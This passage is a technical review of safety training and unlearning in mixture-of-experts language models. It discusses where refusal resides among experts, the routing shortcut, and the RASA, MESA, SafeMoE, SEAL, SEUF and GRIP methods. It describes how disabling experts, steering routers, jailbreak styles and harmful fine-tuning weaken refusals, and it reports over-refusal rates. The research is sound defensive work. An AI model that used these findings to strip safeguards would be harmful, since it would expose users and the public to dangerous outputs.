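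Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much error later routers add to derivative-based predictions of what happens when experts are swapped. On multiple-choice questions, they swapped an active expert for an inactive one in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and recorded the change in the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its strongest rival. A derivative-based prediction that also used second derivatives at five points along the change was off by an average of 0.055 on Qwen and 0.12 on Gemma. Using twenty points instead of five barely reduced the errors. When the researchers forced all later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014, while the effects kept more than 90% of their size. Almost all of the error therefore came from later routers switching experts.

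Their remedy uses the model's own routing rules. They record the experts' scores and outputs for the original prompt, including those of candidates that the router did not select, and use them to estimate the effect of a swap twice, once letting later layers change experts ($S_{\text{nat}}$) and once not ($S_{\text{fix}}$). They add the difference to the derivative-based prediction:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{derivative}} + S_{\text{nat}} - S_{\text{fix}}.$$

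This correction reduced the error by 60 to 63% on Qwen and 22 to 47% on Gemma, depending on the set of questions. The improvement matters for auditing because analysts often use derivatives to decide which parts of a model to test. On Qwen, the derivative method found 63% of the five most influential combinations of swaps out of 32, and the corrected method found 79%. On Gemma, the correction raised the share from 78% to 83%, which is barely more than the margin of error.

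Tracing a circuit requires more than swapping experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski have produced preliminary circuit graphs for MoE models with up to 512 experts per layer, and found that a few experts have a disproportionate influence on an output. A full tracer would need interpretable features for what each expert computes and some account of which experts would have run if an earlier feature had been different. The papers here supply parts of this, but none combines them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction currently takes more computation than making the swap and running the model to see the effect.

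## How refusal is spread across experts, and safety training that accounts for routing

Suppose a user asks an MoE model how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses. Its experts could have produced that refusal in two ways. Perhaps the routers pick up that the request is harmful and select experts that specialise in refusing. Or perhaps the routers respond to the subject and select the experts that handle chemistry, and those experts have learned which chemistry questions to refuse. (Attention runs for every token in either case and probably does part of the work.)

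The two accounts call for different safety training. If refusal comes from specialized experts, a developer must ensure that harmful requests reach those experts, however the user words them. If refusal comes from the topic experts, every expert that stores dangerous knowledge needs safety training, and protecting the router achieves less.

### Refusing experts or topic experts

The main evidence that refusal depends on a few experts comes from *SAFEX* (2025), a study of four open-weight MoE models. In each model, disabling a specific small set of experts lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by about 20 percentage points. The set contained 12 of 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and only two in Mixtral-8x7B. Disabling a different set of 15 experts in the Qwen model changed the rate by only 7 points, so the effect depends on which experts are disabled.

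The dependence is less extreme than "12 out of 6,144" suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs only 384 experts per token (8 in each of 48 layers), so 12 frequently used experts can account for up to 3% of a token's expert computation. The same calculation gives 3 to 5% for the other three models. In all four models, about three quarters of the refusals remained, so most did not need these experts.

Another set of experts in the same study seemed to detect harmful content. Probes trained on their outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes trained on randomly chosen nearby experts. However, the harmful prompts were about topics such as fraud and illegal activities, while the harmless ones were neutral, so a probe could have done well just by telling the topics apart.

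Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, identified experts that run more often on one of two contrasting kinds of text, such as safe and unsafe responses. Shifting the router's scores slightly toward the experts associated with safe behaviour raised the rate of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The opposite shift lowered safety by up to 41 points, which they take as a sign that safety training has reached only some of the possible routes through these models.

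The same method also changes behaviour unrelated to refusal. When Qwen3-30B-A3B had to answer from documents that contradicted each other, favouring the experts associated with reading a supplied document raised its accuracy from 28% to 45%. Refusals and instructions are also very different texts, so comparing them would pick out an expert that runs often on apologies even if the refusal originated elsewhere in the model.

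Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) also report in *MESA* that safety-related prompts activate a narrower group of experts than general prompts do. This could mean that a few experts specialise in safety, but it could equally mean that the safety prompts cover fewer subjects.

There is also evidence for the other account. Routing in aligned MoE models seems to depend mostly on the topic of a request, and a model's safety behaviour can change a great deal while its routing hardly changes. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change towards safer behaviour. On one style of jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training), its method raised OLMoE's share of harmless responses from 10% to 100% and left routing nearly unchanged. Routing on those prompts moved only about a ninth as far as it did under ordinary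 fine-tuning. So experts can learn to refuse under the existing routing, although this doesn't prove that the developer's own safety training worked that way.

*SAFEX* also reports that harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones activated similar sets of experts. This fits routing by topic better than routing by harmfulness, which should have sent the two kinds of request to different experts.

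Much of the remaining evidence fits both accounts. Disabling certain experts would reduce refusals whether those experts produce refusals or handle subjects that are common in tests of harmful requests. Jailbreaks change which experts run, which could be because they steer requests away from experts that produce refusals. But they also change a request's wording and apparent subject, which would alter routing based on topic too. Sun and colleagues found that disabling the experts most active on harmful prompts usually reduces safety more than disabling randomly chosen ones. But the most active experts process more tokens, so disabling them should do more damage on either account.

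A cleaner test would use pairs of requests that share a subject and nearly all their words, where only one is harmful. If some experts specialize in refusal, routing should differ within a pair. If experts specialize in topics instead, routing should be almost the same, but the experts' outputs should differ. Until someone runs this test on many models, a mixture of the two is the most plausible explanation. It seems unlikely that refusal depends only on reaching the right experts, because when Liang and colleagues tried Fayyaz and colleagues' method against three styles of jailbreak, the share of harmless responses rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

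### How safety training can reroute instead of repair

The usual way to teach refusals is to fine-tune a model on harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers. In an MoE model this adjusts the routers along with the experts, and Liang and colleagues argue that it gives training an easy way out. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the router sends a share $p$ of jailbreak prompts to an unsafe expert that answers a fraction $u$ of them, and the rest to a safer expert that answers a fraction $s$. The overall rate of harmful answers is

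$$h = p\,u + (1-p)\,s.$$

With $p=0.8$, $u=0.9$ and $s=0.05$, it is 0.73. Training can repair the unsafe expert, so that $u$ falls to 0.05 and $h$ does too. Or it can leave that expert alone and teach the router to avoid it. If $p$ falls to 0.02, $h$ is 0.067, which looks almost as good on a test. But if a new kind of prompt brings $p$ back to 0.8, the repaired model still gives harmful answers 5% of the time and the rerouted one is back at 73%. (Unlearning has a similar shortcut.)

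To measure how much of this happens in practice, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE selected as it processed jailbreak prompts. They then ran the safety-trained models on the same prompts, making them use the recorded experts. The table gives the share of responses that another language model judged harmless. RASA is the method Liang and colleagues propose.

| Jailbreak style | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
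|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Only a quarter to a half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning remained when the original routing was restored. Training had repaired the experts to some extent, but more than half of the gain depended on the new routes. Mixtral-8x7B showed a drop of similar size.

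The small drops for RASA are less informative, because RASA had barely changed the routing and so restoring the original routing disturbed the model much less. The ordinary fine-tuning was also very crude. It produced OLMoE models that refused between 72% and 100% of the harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in XSTest, and scored between 0.01 and 0.37 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 0.62 for the original model. No developer would release such a model. The experiment establishes that the shortcut exists, but developers who train more carefully may get less of it.

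### Repairing experts while holding routing steady

RASA repeats a cycle of two phases. It starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, it measures how much more often the expert runs on the second kind:

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused}).$$

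If an expert runs on 30% of the successful jailbreaks and 10% of the refused prompts, its score is 0.2. The method selects the 10 to 15% of experts with the highest scores. Liang and colleagues call these experts "safety-critical", which is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in *SAFEX*, where safety-critical experts help the model refuse.

In the first phase, the routers are frozen and only the selected experts learn, from a varied set of refusals. Since the jailbreak prompts still go to the same experts, training can't succeed by sending them elsewhere. In the second phase the experts are frozen and only the routers learn. Their target in each layer is the average distribution of router probabilities on the refused prompts, $\bar p_{\text{ref}}$, and the penalty for deviating from it on jailbreaks is

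$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \bar p^{(l)}_{\text{jail}}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The second phase is needed because the first can't repair everything. A new jailbreak may reach experts that were never selected, and the router may start sending harmless questions to experts that have just learned to refuse.

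After three such rounds with all three jailbreak styles, at least 98% of OLMoE's responses to held-out jailbreaks were harmless, as were at least 97% of Mixtral's and all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. Qwen had started below 10%. The training largely preserved general ability. Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on GSM8K and rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on MMLU, though Liang and colleagues do not count the rise as a real gain because they trained on no general data. The main drawback was over-refusal. Qwen refused 24% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 5%, and OLMoE also refused 24%, up from 17%.

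It is less clear how far the repair extends beyond the wording it was trained on. After training only on persuasion, Qwen refused all the harmful requests phrased that way, but only 6% of those in nested fiction and none of those in scrambled text. The experts seem to have learned to refuse a style more than a kind of content. XSTest would not show whether they now refuse harmless requests in that style, because its questions are in plain language. After training on all three styles, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 87 to 99% of a separate set of harmful requests in the same styles. A version of RASA made for conversations reached only 45 to 55% against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns.

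Liang and colleagues also tried to show that they had found the right experts. Restoring the selected experts' original parameters lowered harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts lowered them only to 92%. The random experts are a weak control, however, because RASA trains only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had never changed. In a better test, they copied the repaired experts into the original model, and harmless responses rose from 10% to 74%. This indicates that most of the repair is in the experts, not the routers.

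When Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts instead, the models refused jailbreaks in the training style about as well and generalised better to other styles. After training on scrambled text alone, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 96% of the nested-fiction prompts, against 18% with the selected experts. But over-refusal was 22 to 72 points higher. Liang and colleagues interpret this as another case of the routing shortcut. That is a little odd, because the random experts were trained with the same controls on routing. A simpler explanation is that almost any experts can learn to refuse, and choosing them well limits over-refusal.

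### Spreading safety over more experts

Whereas RASA is meant to preserve the original routing, MESA, by Sun and colleagues, deliberately changes some of it so that refusals no longer depend on the few experts that process most harmful requests. This requires choosing additional experts that can learn to refuse without damaging the model's other abilities.

MESA ranks all experts by how often they run on a mixed sample of 1,000 safety and general prompts. Each expert gets a percentile rank $f$, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, and a cost of recruiting it for safety:

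$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}.$$

With $\alpha=20$, the value used for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA's penalty is lowest for experts at rank 20. The penalty is 1.28 times as high for the most used expert, 6.4 times as high at rank 80, and about 89 times as high at rank 95. So MESA spreads safety from the most used experts to other fairly heavily used ones, and mostly leaves the rarely used experts alone.

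Sun and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to avoid rarely used experts. One is that the change to the router needed to bring an expert into use grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is its current probability. An expert with a hundredth of the probability needs a change ten times as large. The other concerns damage to general ability when training changes an expert's parameters by $\Delta\theta$:

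$$\text{expected damage} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\bar p\,\Lambda.$$

Here $\bar p$ is how often the expert runs and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the model's error rises when its parameters change. If $\Lambda$ grows faster than $\bar p$ shrinks, this bound becomes infinite for experts that almost never run. But Sun and colleagues assume that growth instead of deriving it, and an upper bound only limits how bad the damage could be.

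The selection itself uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. MESA looks for a new allocation $\pi$ of expert use that is cheap but also close to the current use $P$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \langle \pi, C\rangle + \epsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, P).$$

The first term is the total cost, and $\epsilon$ controls how closely the allocation stays to the current one. The experts with the largest shares of $\pi^*$ (the top 15% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the top 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B) are then trained on the safety data.

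During training, the same formula gives the router a target for every input. For a single token, it reduces to multiplying each expert's original probability by $e^{-C/\epsilon}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if three experts have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $C/\epsilon$ values of 1, 0 and 2, their targets are about 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. For general text, MESA sets all costs to zero, so the target is the original routing.

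Sun and colleagues compared MESA with several alternatives on the same two models. All used 30,000 examples, half about safety and half about helpfulness, except STAIR-DPO, which used its own reasoning and preference data. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. WildJailbreak and Strata are collections of jailbreaks, and their columns show the percentage of safe responses. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

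| Training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 42.1 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 92.0 | 16.2 | 31.1 | 53.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 44.1 | 64.0 | 59.1 | 37.8 | 54.1 |
| STAIR-DPO | 83.6 | 93.0 | 15.5 | 26.2 | 54.1 |
| Low-rank updates (SAFEx) | 64.0 | 81.0 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 54.3 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 42.1 | 53.9 |

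The SAFEx row is a repair based on the experts identified in *SAFEX*. It trains a low-rank update, which means that a weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A matrix of 2,048 by 512 has about a million entries. If $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, the two together have about 164,000, so the update takes fewer resources to train and can change less. In their version of this repair, Sun and colleagues used 16 instead of 64, applied the updates to the 15 most active candidate experts, and merged them into the weights. The resulting model was safer than the original and kept its mathematical ability, but its safety on WildJailbreak improved by less than half as much as with MESA. They argue that the repair strengthens existing safety experts without creating new ones. The repair may also have improved safety less because it trains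 too few parameters, and its inventors might have tuned it better.

MESA's lead is large on DeepSeek-V2-Lite but much smaller on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3, MESA scored 97.7 on WildJailbreak and 99.0 on Strata, while plain reinforcement learning, which takes no account of experts, scored 94.4 and 96.0. Reinforcement learning also kept slightly more general ability, scoring 76.0 to MESA's 69.4 on the programming test MBPP+ and 52.0 to MESA's 49.5 on the science test GPQA. So an MoE model doesn't always need safety training designed for MoE models. None of the benchmarks in this comparison measures over-refusal, which was the main drawback of RASA.

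Optimal transport seems to matter less than control of routing. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a simple rule that picks experts from the middle of the ranking scored 79.2 on WildJailbreak and 59.0 on GSM8K, compared with 83.1 and 61.0 for optimal transport selection without the routing targets. Adding the targets to optimal transport selection raised its scores to 90.9 and 66.1. The targets helped general ability much more on Qwen, where they raised GSM8K from 49.2 to 96.4. Training the router alone raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's WildJailbreak score only from 43.4 to 60.2. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that training only the router in OLMoE left the model less safe than the original on two jailbreak styles.

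Sun and colleagues attacked the routing in their DeepSeek models, and the attack failed completely against MESA, ordinary fine-tuning and STAIR-DPO. The result for ordinary fine-tuning seems to conflict with the shortcut, because a model made safe mainly by rerouting should have been vulnerable. But in a comparable test by Liang and colleagues on OLMoE, an attack succeeded 60% of the time against ordinary fine-tuning and 12% against RASA. The attacks, models and training data all differ, so either group's result may depend on its setup.

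### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Models are often trained further after safety training. Companies let customers fine-tune them on their own data, which can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how far the router's probabilities at the last token of a harmful request diverged from those of the original safety-trained model. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this drift grew as fine-tuning went on, and so did the share of unsafe responses. Both increases occurred with ordinary instruction data and were much larger when the data included harmful examples.

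The correlation alone doesn't show that drift causes the loss of safety, since almost anything that grows during training would correlate with it. The stronger evidence is that limiting the drift prevents most of the loss. The method of Kim and colleagues, SafeMoE, records the original model's routing on 100 harmful requests. By default it interrupts fine-tuning once per pass through the data to reduce the penalty

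$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\sigma\!\left(r^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(x)/\tau\right) \Vert\; \sigma\!\left(r^{(l)}(x)/\tau\right)\right),$$

where $r^{(l)}(x)$ are the router's scores in layer $l$ and $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. A small $\tau$ makes the penalty concentrate on the top-ranked experts. If two experts have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau=1$ but 0.88 and 0.12 at $\tau=0.5$.

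Kim and colleagues tested the penalty on eight models with between 7 and 141 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data that contained harmful examples. In the three smaller models, trained to summarise dialogues, the penalty reduced unsafe responses to harmful requests from 49–70% to 0–5%, and accuracy on the task dropped by at most one point. When OLMoE was trained on a database task, 17% of its responses were still unsafe with the penalty. In the five larger models, which include gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, unsafe responses fell from 67–84% to 2–8%. The penalty added about 2% to the training time. Mixing safe examples into the data, a remedy that doesn't take the architecture into account, worked well for Qwen1.5-MoE, but 46% of OLMoE's responses were still unsafe.

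This seems to support the idea that refusing depends on reaching the right experts, but the penalty affects more than the routers. A router's scores depend on what all the earlier layers have computed, so to keep the scores the same, training also has to preserve much of how the model represents harmful requests. That could protect refusals wherever they come from. It would also explain why penalizing only the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as penalizing all of them, since constraining the upper layers also constrains the ones below.

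It is uncertain where safety is located in OLMoE. Kim and colleagues saw the largest drift in the upper layers. In the same model, almost all the experts that RASA selected for repair were in the first four of 16 layers, but the selected experts were evenly spread across layers when Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches first. These methods measure different things, and neither result establishes where refusal happens.

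SafeMoE works for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. Someone who downloads a model's weights can simply leave the penalty out.

### Training the expert that always runs

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) applies safety training to the shared experts, which some MoE models run for every token. It adds low-rank updates to these experts in every layer and freezes everything else, so the trained parameters make up 0.06 to 0.25% of the model. Each of the 41,251 training examples pairs a safe response with an unsafe response to the same prompt. The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the safe response more probable relative to the unsafe one than it was in the original model.

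The table shows the percentage of harmful requests and jailbreaks that each model answered before and after, and its average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Total parameters | Harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14 billion | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 16 billion | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
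| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Given how little training it takes, this method makes models much better at refusing plain harmful requests, with almost no loss of ability. Jailbreaks still succeed from a quarter to more than half of the time, much more often than after RASA or MESA, though the methods were tested differently. A variant that protects neurons already involved in safety made little further difference.

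Meng and colleagues compared training shared experts with training routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. With about the same number of trained parameters, training routed experts cut the share of harmful requests the model answered to 22.2%, while training shared experts cut it to 13.1%. Training four to five times as many parameters in routed experts cut it only to 18.8%, and training both kinds cut it to 8.2%. Training the shared expert likely works better because it learns from and acts on every token, while the router selects 4 of 60 routed experts, so an average routed expert processes one token in 15.

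These results don't show that refusal was originally in the shared expert. Meng and colleagues counted neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and found them slightly less dense in shared experts than in routed ones. This is weak evidence that safety is widely spread, because they define such neurons relative to the others in the same expert, so nearly every expert will have some.

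They present the shared expert as independent of the router, which is only partly true. The router cannot switch it off, but its output goes into the residual stream, which routers in later layers take as input. This may explain an unexpected result in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has a small shared expert of 512 neurons. When the model's routed experts were damaged, the version with extra safety training answered 13.2% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for the original. Meng and colleagues suggest that the extra training had shifted the routing in a way the damaged experts could no longer compensate for.

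### Larger models and dense models

The largest model in any of these repair studies has 141 billion parameters. RASA was tested on models of up to 47 billion, SEAL up to 35 billion and MESA up to 30 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each have over a trillion, and Liang et al. and Sun et al. acknowledge having no results at that scale.

The basic problem should occur in models of any size, because a training objective that scores only the answers can't distinguish a repaired expert from an avoided one. SafeMoE worked about as well at 141 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but the largest model it was tested on, Mixtral-8x22B, has only eight experts per layer. The sparsest models in that study activate one routed expert in 16, compared with one in 64 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would receive a quarter as much of the same safety data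 as each expert in those models, and more experts might go unrepaired. DeepSeek surely has far more safety data than these researchers did, which could make up for the difference.

Other details of the large models could matter too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigns experts by the token's identity alone in its first three MoE layers, so safety training can't change the routing there. SEAL needs shared experts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have only one or two per layer beside hundreds of routed experts. SEAL may work poorly on them, since the result for the small shared expert in Qwen3.5 was weak. The percentages from small models are therefore poor predictions for large ones, though the test with the original routing is simple enough for a developer to run on a model of any size.

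It is also unclear whether any of this fragility is specific to MoE models. *SAFEX* found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 28 in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, and the two may not have had the same safety training. The study also did not remove parts of the dense models to test how much refusal depended on those parts.

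Refusal may be just as localised in dense models. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work that traced safety in dense models to particular layers and neurons. Localisation is easier to see in MoE models because experts divide the feed-forward parameters into labelled pieces that researchers can count. A fair comparison would use a dense and an MoE model with the same data and safety training, and measure what share of the computation run for each token is needed for refusal. In the MoE models in *SAFEX*, 3 to 5% of the expert computation accounted for about a quarter of refusals, but there is no matching figure for a dense model.

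## Unlearning when a router chooses the parameters

A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can still have dangerous knowledge in its weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune the refusal away. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The researcher collects a forget set, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, and a retain set of text that the model should still handle well. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the existing model.

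The standard objective, called gradient difference, is

$$\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\ell^{f}_i(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\ell^{r}_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error in predicting token $i$, and $N_f$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the two sets. Because of the minus sign, training raises the error on the forget set, while the second term keeps it low on the retain set. Gradient ascent uses only the first term. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces that term with one that levels off, so that training doesn't push the error up forever. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal vectors, pushing them in a fixed random direction on forget text and holding them near their original values on retain text.

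Most of the experiments below use WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model with none of this knowledge should score about 25%. MMLU measures how much general knowledge remains.

### The routing shortcut

In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of how unlearning goes wrong in MoE models. They applied four unlearning methods to two MoE models and two dense ones. The MoE models mostly forgot less and lost more general ability. In Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient ascent lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also lowered the MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%.

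To find out why, they tracked which experts ran. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens in the forget set. As unlearning went on, the router picked fewer of its original experts for that text. This is expert selection shift. Safety training can similarly reroute jailbreaks without repairing the unsafe experts. The forget loss falls because the router no longer sends the text to the experts that have the knowledge. Those experts then stop changing, since an expert learns only from the tokens it processes. Their replacements receive the unlearning updates instead and lose their unrelated abilities.

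Freezing a router during unlearning doesn't guarantee that it will send each token to the same expert, because its input depends on earlier layers. Suppose a router picks one of two experts, whose learned vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A token with the vector (0.6, 0.5) goes to the first expert. If unlearning changes an earlier layer so that the token arrives as (0.5, 0.6), it goes to the second expert, even though the router's parameters haven't changed.

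Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, measured how much this matters. Their routing stability is the Jaccard similarity between the experts picked before and after unlearning,

$$\text{stability} = \frac{|\text{before} \cap \text{after}|}{|\text{before} \cup \text{after}|},$$

averaged over layers and retain-set inputs. If a router picks six experts before and six after, and four are the same, the two sets together contain 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 different experts, so the similarity is 4/8 = 0.5. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks eight experts per layer, RMU reduced stability to 0.43, which corresponds to keeping about five of the eight. Freezing the router raised it only to 0.57, or about six of the eight.

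MMLU accuracy fell from about 70% in the original model to 35% after unlearning without a frozen router and 32% with one. More stable routing did not preserve ability here, so something besides the routing shift must be damaging the model. Routing stability was also measured only on the retain set, which doesn't show whether hazardous questions still reach the experts that store the answers.

### SEUF: unlearning in one expert

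Zhuang and colleagues' remedy, SEUF, confines the update to the expert most involved with the forget set. It runs a sample of at least 100,000 forget tokens through the model, averages the weight that the router gives each expert, and picks the expert with the highest average in the whole model. Only this expert and its router vector are trainable. An extra penalty keeps the expert active:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \lVert g - a \rVert^2,$$

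where $g$ contains the router's outputs for that layer, and $a$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all others. Any of the usual forget and retain losses can supply the rest of the objective.

With SEUF added to RMU, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 25.4% on the cybersecurity questions and still scored 53.5% on MMLU, compared with 35.6% on MMLU for RMU alone. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, adding SEUF raised the MMLU score from 45.4% to 54.2%, but the model forgot slightly less, scoring 28.6% on the cybersecurity questions instead of 25.3%. SEUF trains only 0.06% of the parameters.

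SEUF probably works by altering one expert's output so that it disrupts the later layers whenever the subject comes up. Keeping the router in place and erasing the right expert is a less likely explanation. In a test with facts about celebrities, switching the anchor penalty off changed MMLU only from 54.9% to 54.4%, and the model forgot the facts completely either way. The choice of expert mattered in Qwen, where training a random one left the cybersecurity score at 35.1%. But in DeepSeek, training a random expert gave 27.2%, slightly better forgetting than training the chosen one. A single expert also can't contain everything a model knows about hacking, so the knowledge in other experts probably survives.

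### GRIP: holding the router to its old choices

GRIP, the method of Zhu and colleagues, lets every expert learn but restricts how the router may change. For each retain input $x$, the change $\Delta w_j$ to expert $j$'s router vector must satisfy

$$\Delta w_j \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if } x \text{ used expert } j, \qquad \Delta w_j \cdot x \le m_j(x) \;\text{ otherwise}.$$

The margin $m_j(x)$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest score among the selected experts. If the lowest selected score is 0.60 and expert $j$ has 0.45, training may raise $j$'s score by up to 0.15. Together, the two rules keep the same experts selected for the retain text without holding every score constant.

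To enforce the equality, GRIP removes the part of each proposed update that lies along the retain inputs. Suppose expert $j$ handles one retain input, (1, 0), and the proposed update is (0.3, −0.8). GRIP reduces it to (0, −0.8), which leaves that input's score unchanged. It then samples retain inputs that did not use the expert, and corrects the update wherever it exceeds a margin. This takes 1.71 times as long as ordinary unlearning. A faster version, which takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary unlearning, runs unlearning without the constraint, then solves for the router weights that best restore the original scores on the retain set.

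The same example shows a gap in the method. If a hazardous token has the vector (0.6, 0.8), its score for expert $j$ would fall by 0.64, so the router might well send it to another expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the retain inputs that use a given expert typically span only about 50 of 2,048 dimensions, so the router can still change in nearly all directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that rerouting is limited because hazardous and harmless text share the same router vectors, but this claim needs testing.

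Their test, called expert forcing, makes the unlearned model use the experts that the original model chose, much as Liang and colleagues did with safety-trained models. If unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, forcing should raise accuracy on hazardous questions. The table shows results for RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the rise in accuracy under forcing, in percentage points, in the last column.

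| Router | Experts updated | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Stability | Regained by forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | all | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 11 |
| Soft penalty (SEUF) | one | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 8 |
| Soft penalty | all | 26% | 47% | 0.88 | 7 |
| GRIP's constraint | one | 27% | 60% | 0.96 | 7 |
| GRIP's constraint (GRIP) | all | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 3 |

The strict constraint keeps routing stable, but alone it hardly reduces the knowledge that forcing recovers. A larger reduction requires both the constraint and updates to all the experts, which supports the suspicion that SEUF leaves knowledge in experts it does not update.

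The forced scores cover only questions whose experts changed, while the ordinary scores seem to cover the whole test, so the differences between them are approximate. Zhu and colleagues also ran forcing only on the slower version of GRIP. Forcing would be more informative on the faster version, which allows the shortcut during training and repairs the router afterwards.

Another experiment also constrained the routing of the forget set, and the cybersecurity score fell only to 31%. Some of ordinary GRIP's forgetting may therefore still come from rerouting, or the two constraints together may restrict training too much.

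### TRACE: protecting the experts that the retain set misses

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found a further cause of damage, which would exist even if routing never changed. If an expert runs on a share $p^f$ of forget tokens and a share $p^r$ of retain tokens, the gradient it receives is

$$-\,p^f\,\bar g^f + \lambda\,p^r\,\bar g^r,$$

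where $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ are the average gradients from the tokens that reach it. Take an expert that runs on 40% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens. With $\lambda=1$ and average gradients of equal size, the push to forget is 20 times as strong as the push to retain. Setting $\lambda$ to 20 would balance this expert. But for another expert that runs on 10% of both sets, retaining would then outweigh forgetting by 20 to 1. No single $\lambda$ suits both.

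TRACE first selects the experts that run unusually often on the forget set, then trains only those. To set the threshold, it takes the share of forget tokens each expert runs on and adds 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles to the upper quartile. For example, if the middle half of all experts run on 5 to 13% of forget tokens, the threshold is 13 + 1.5 × 8 = 25%.

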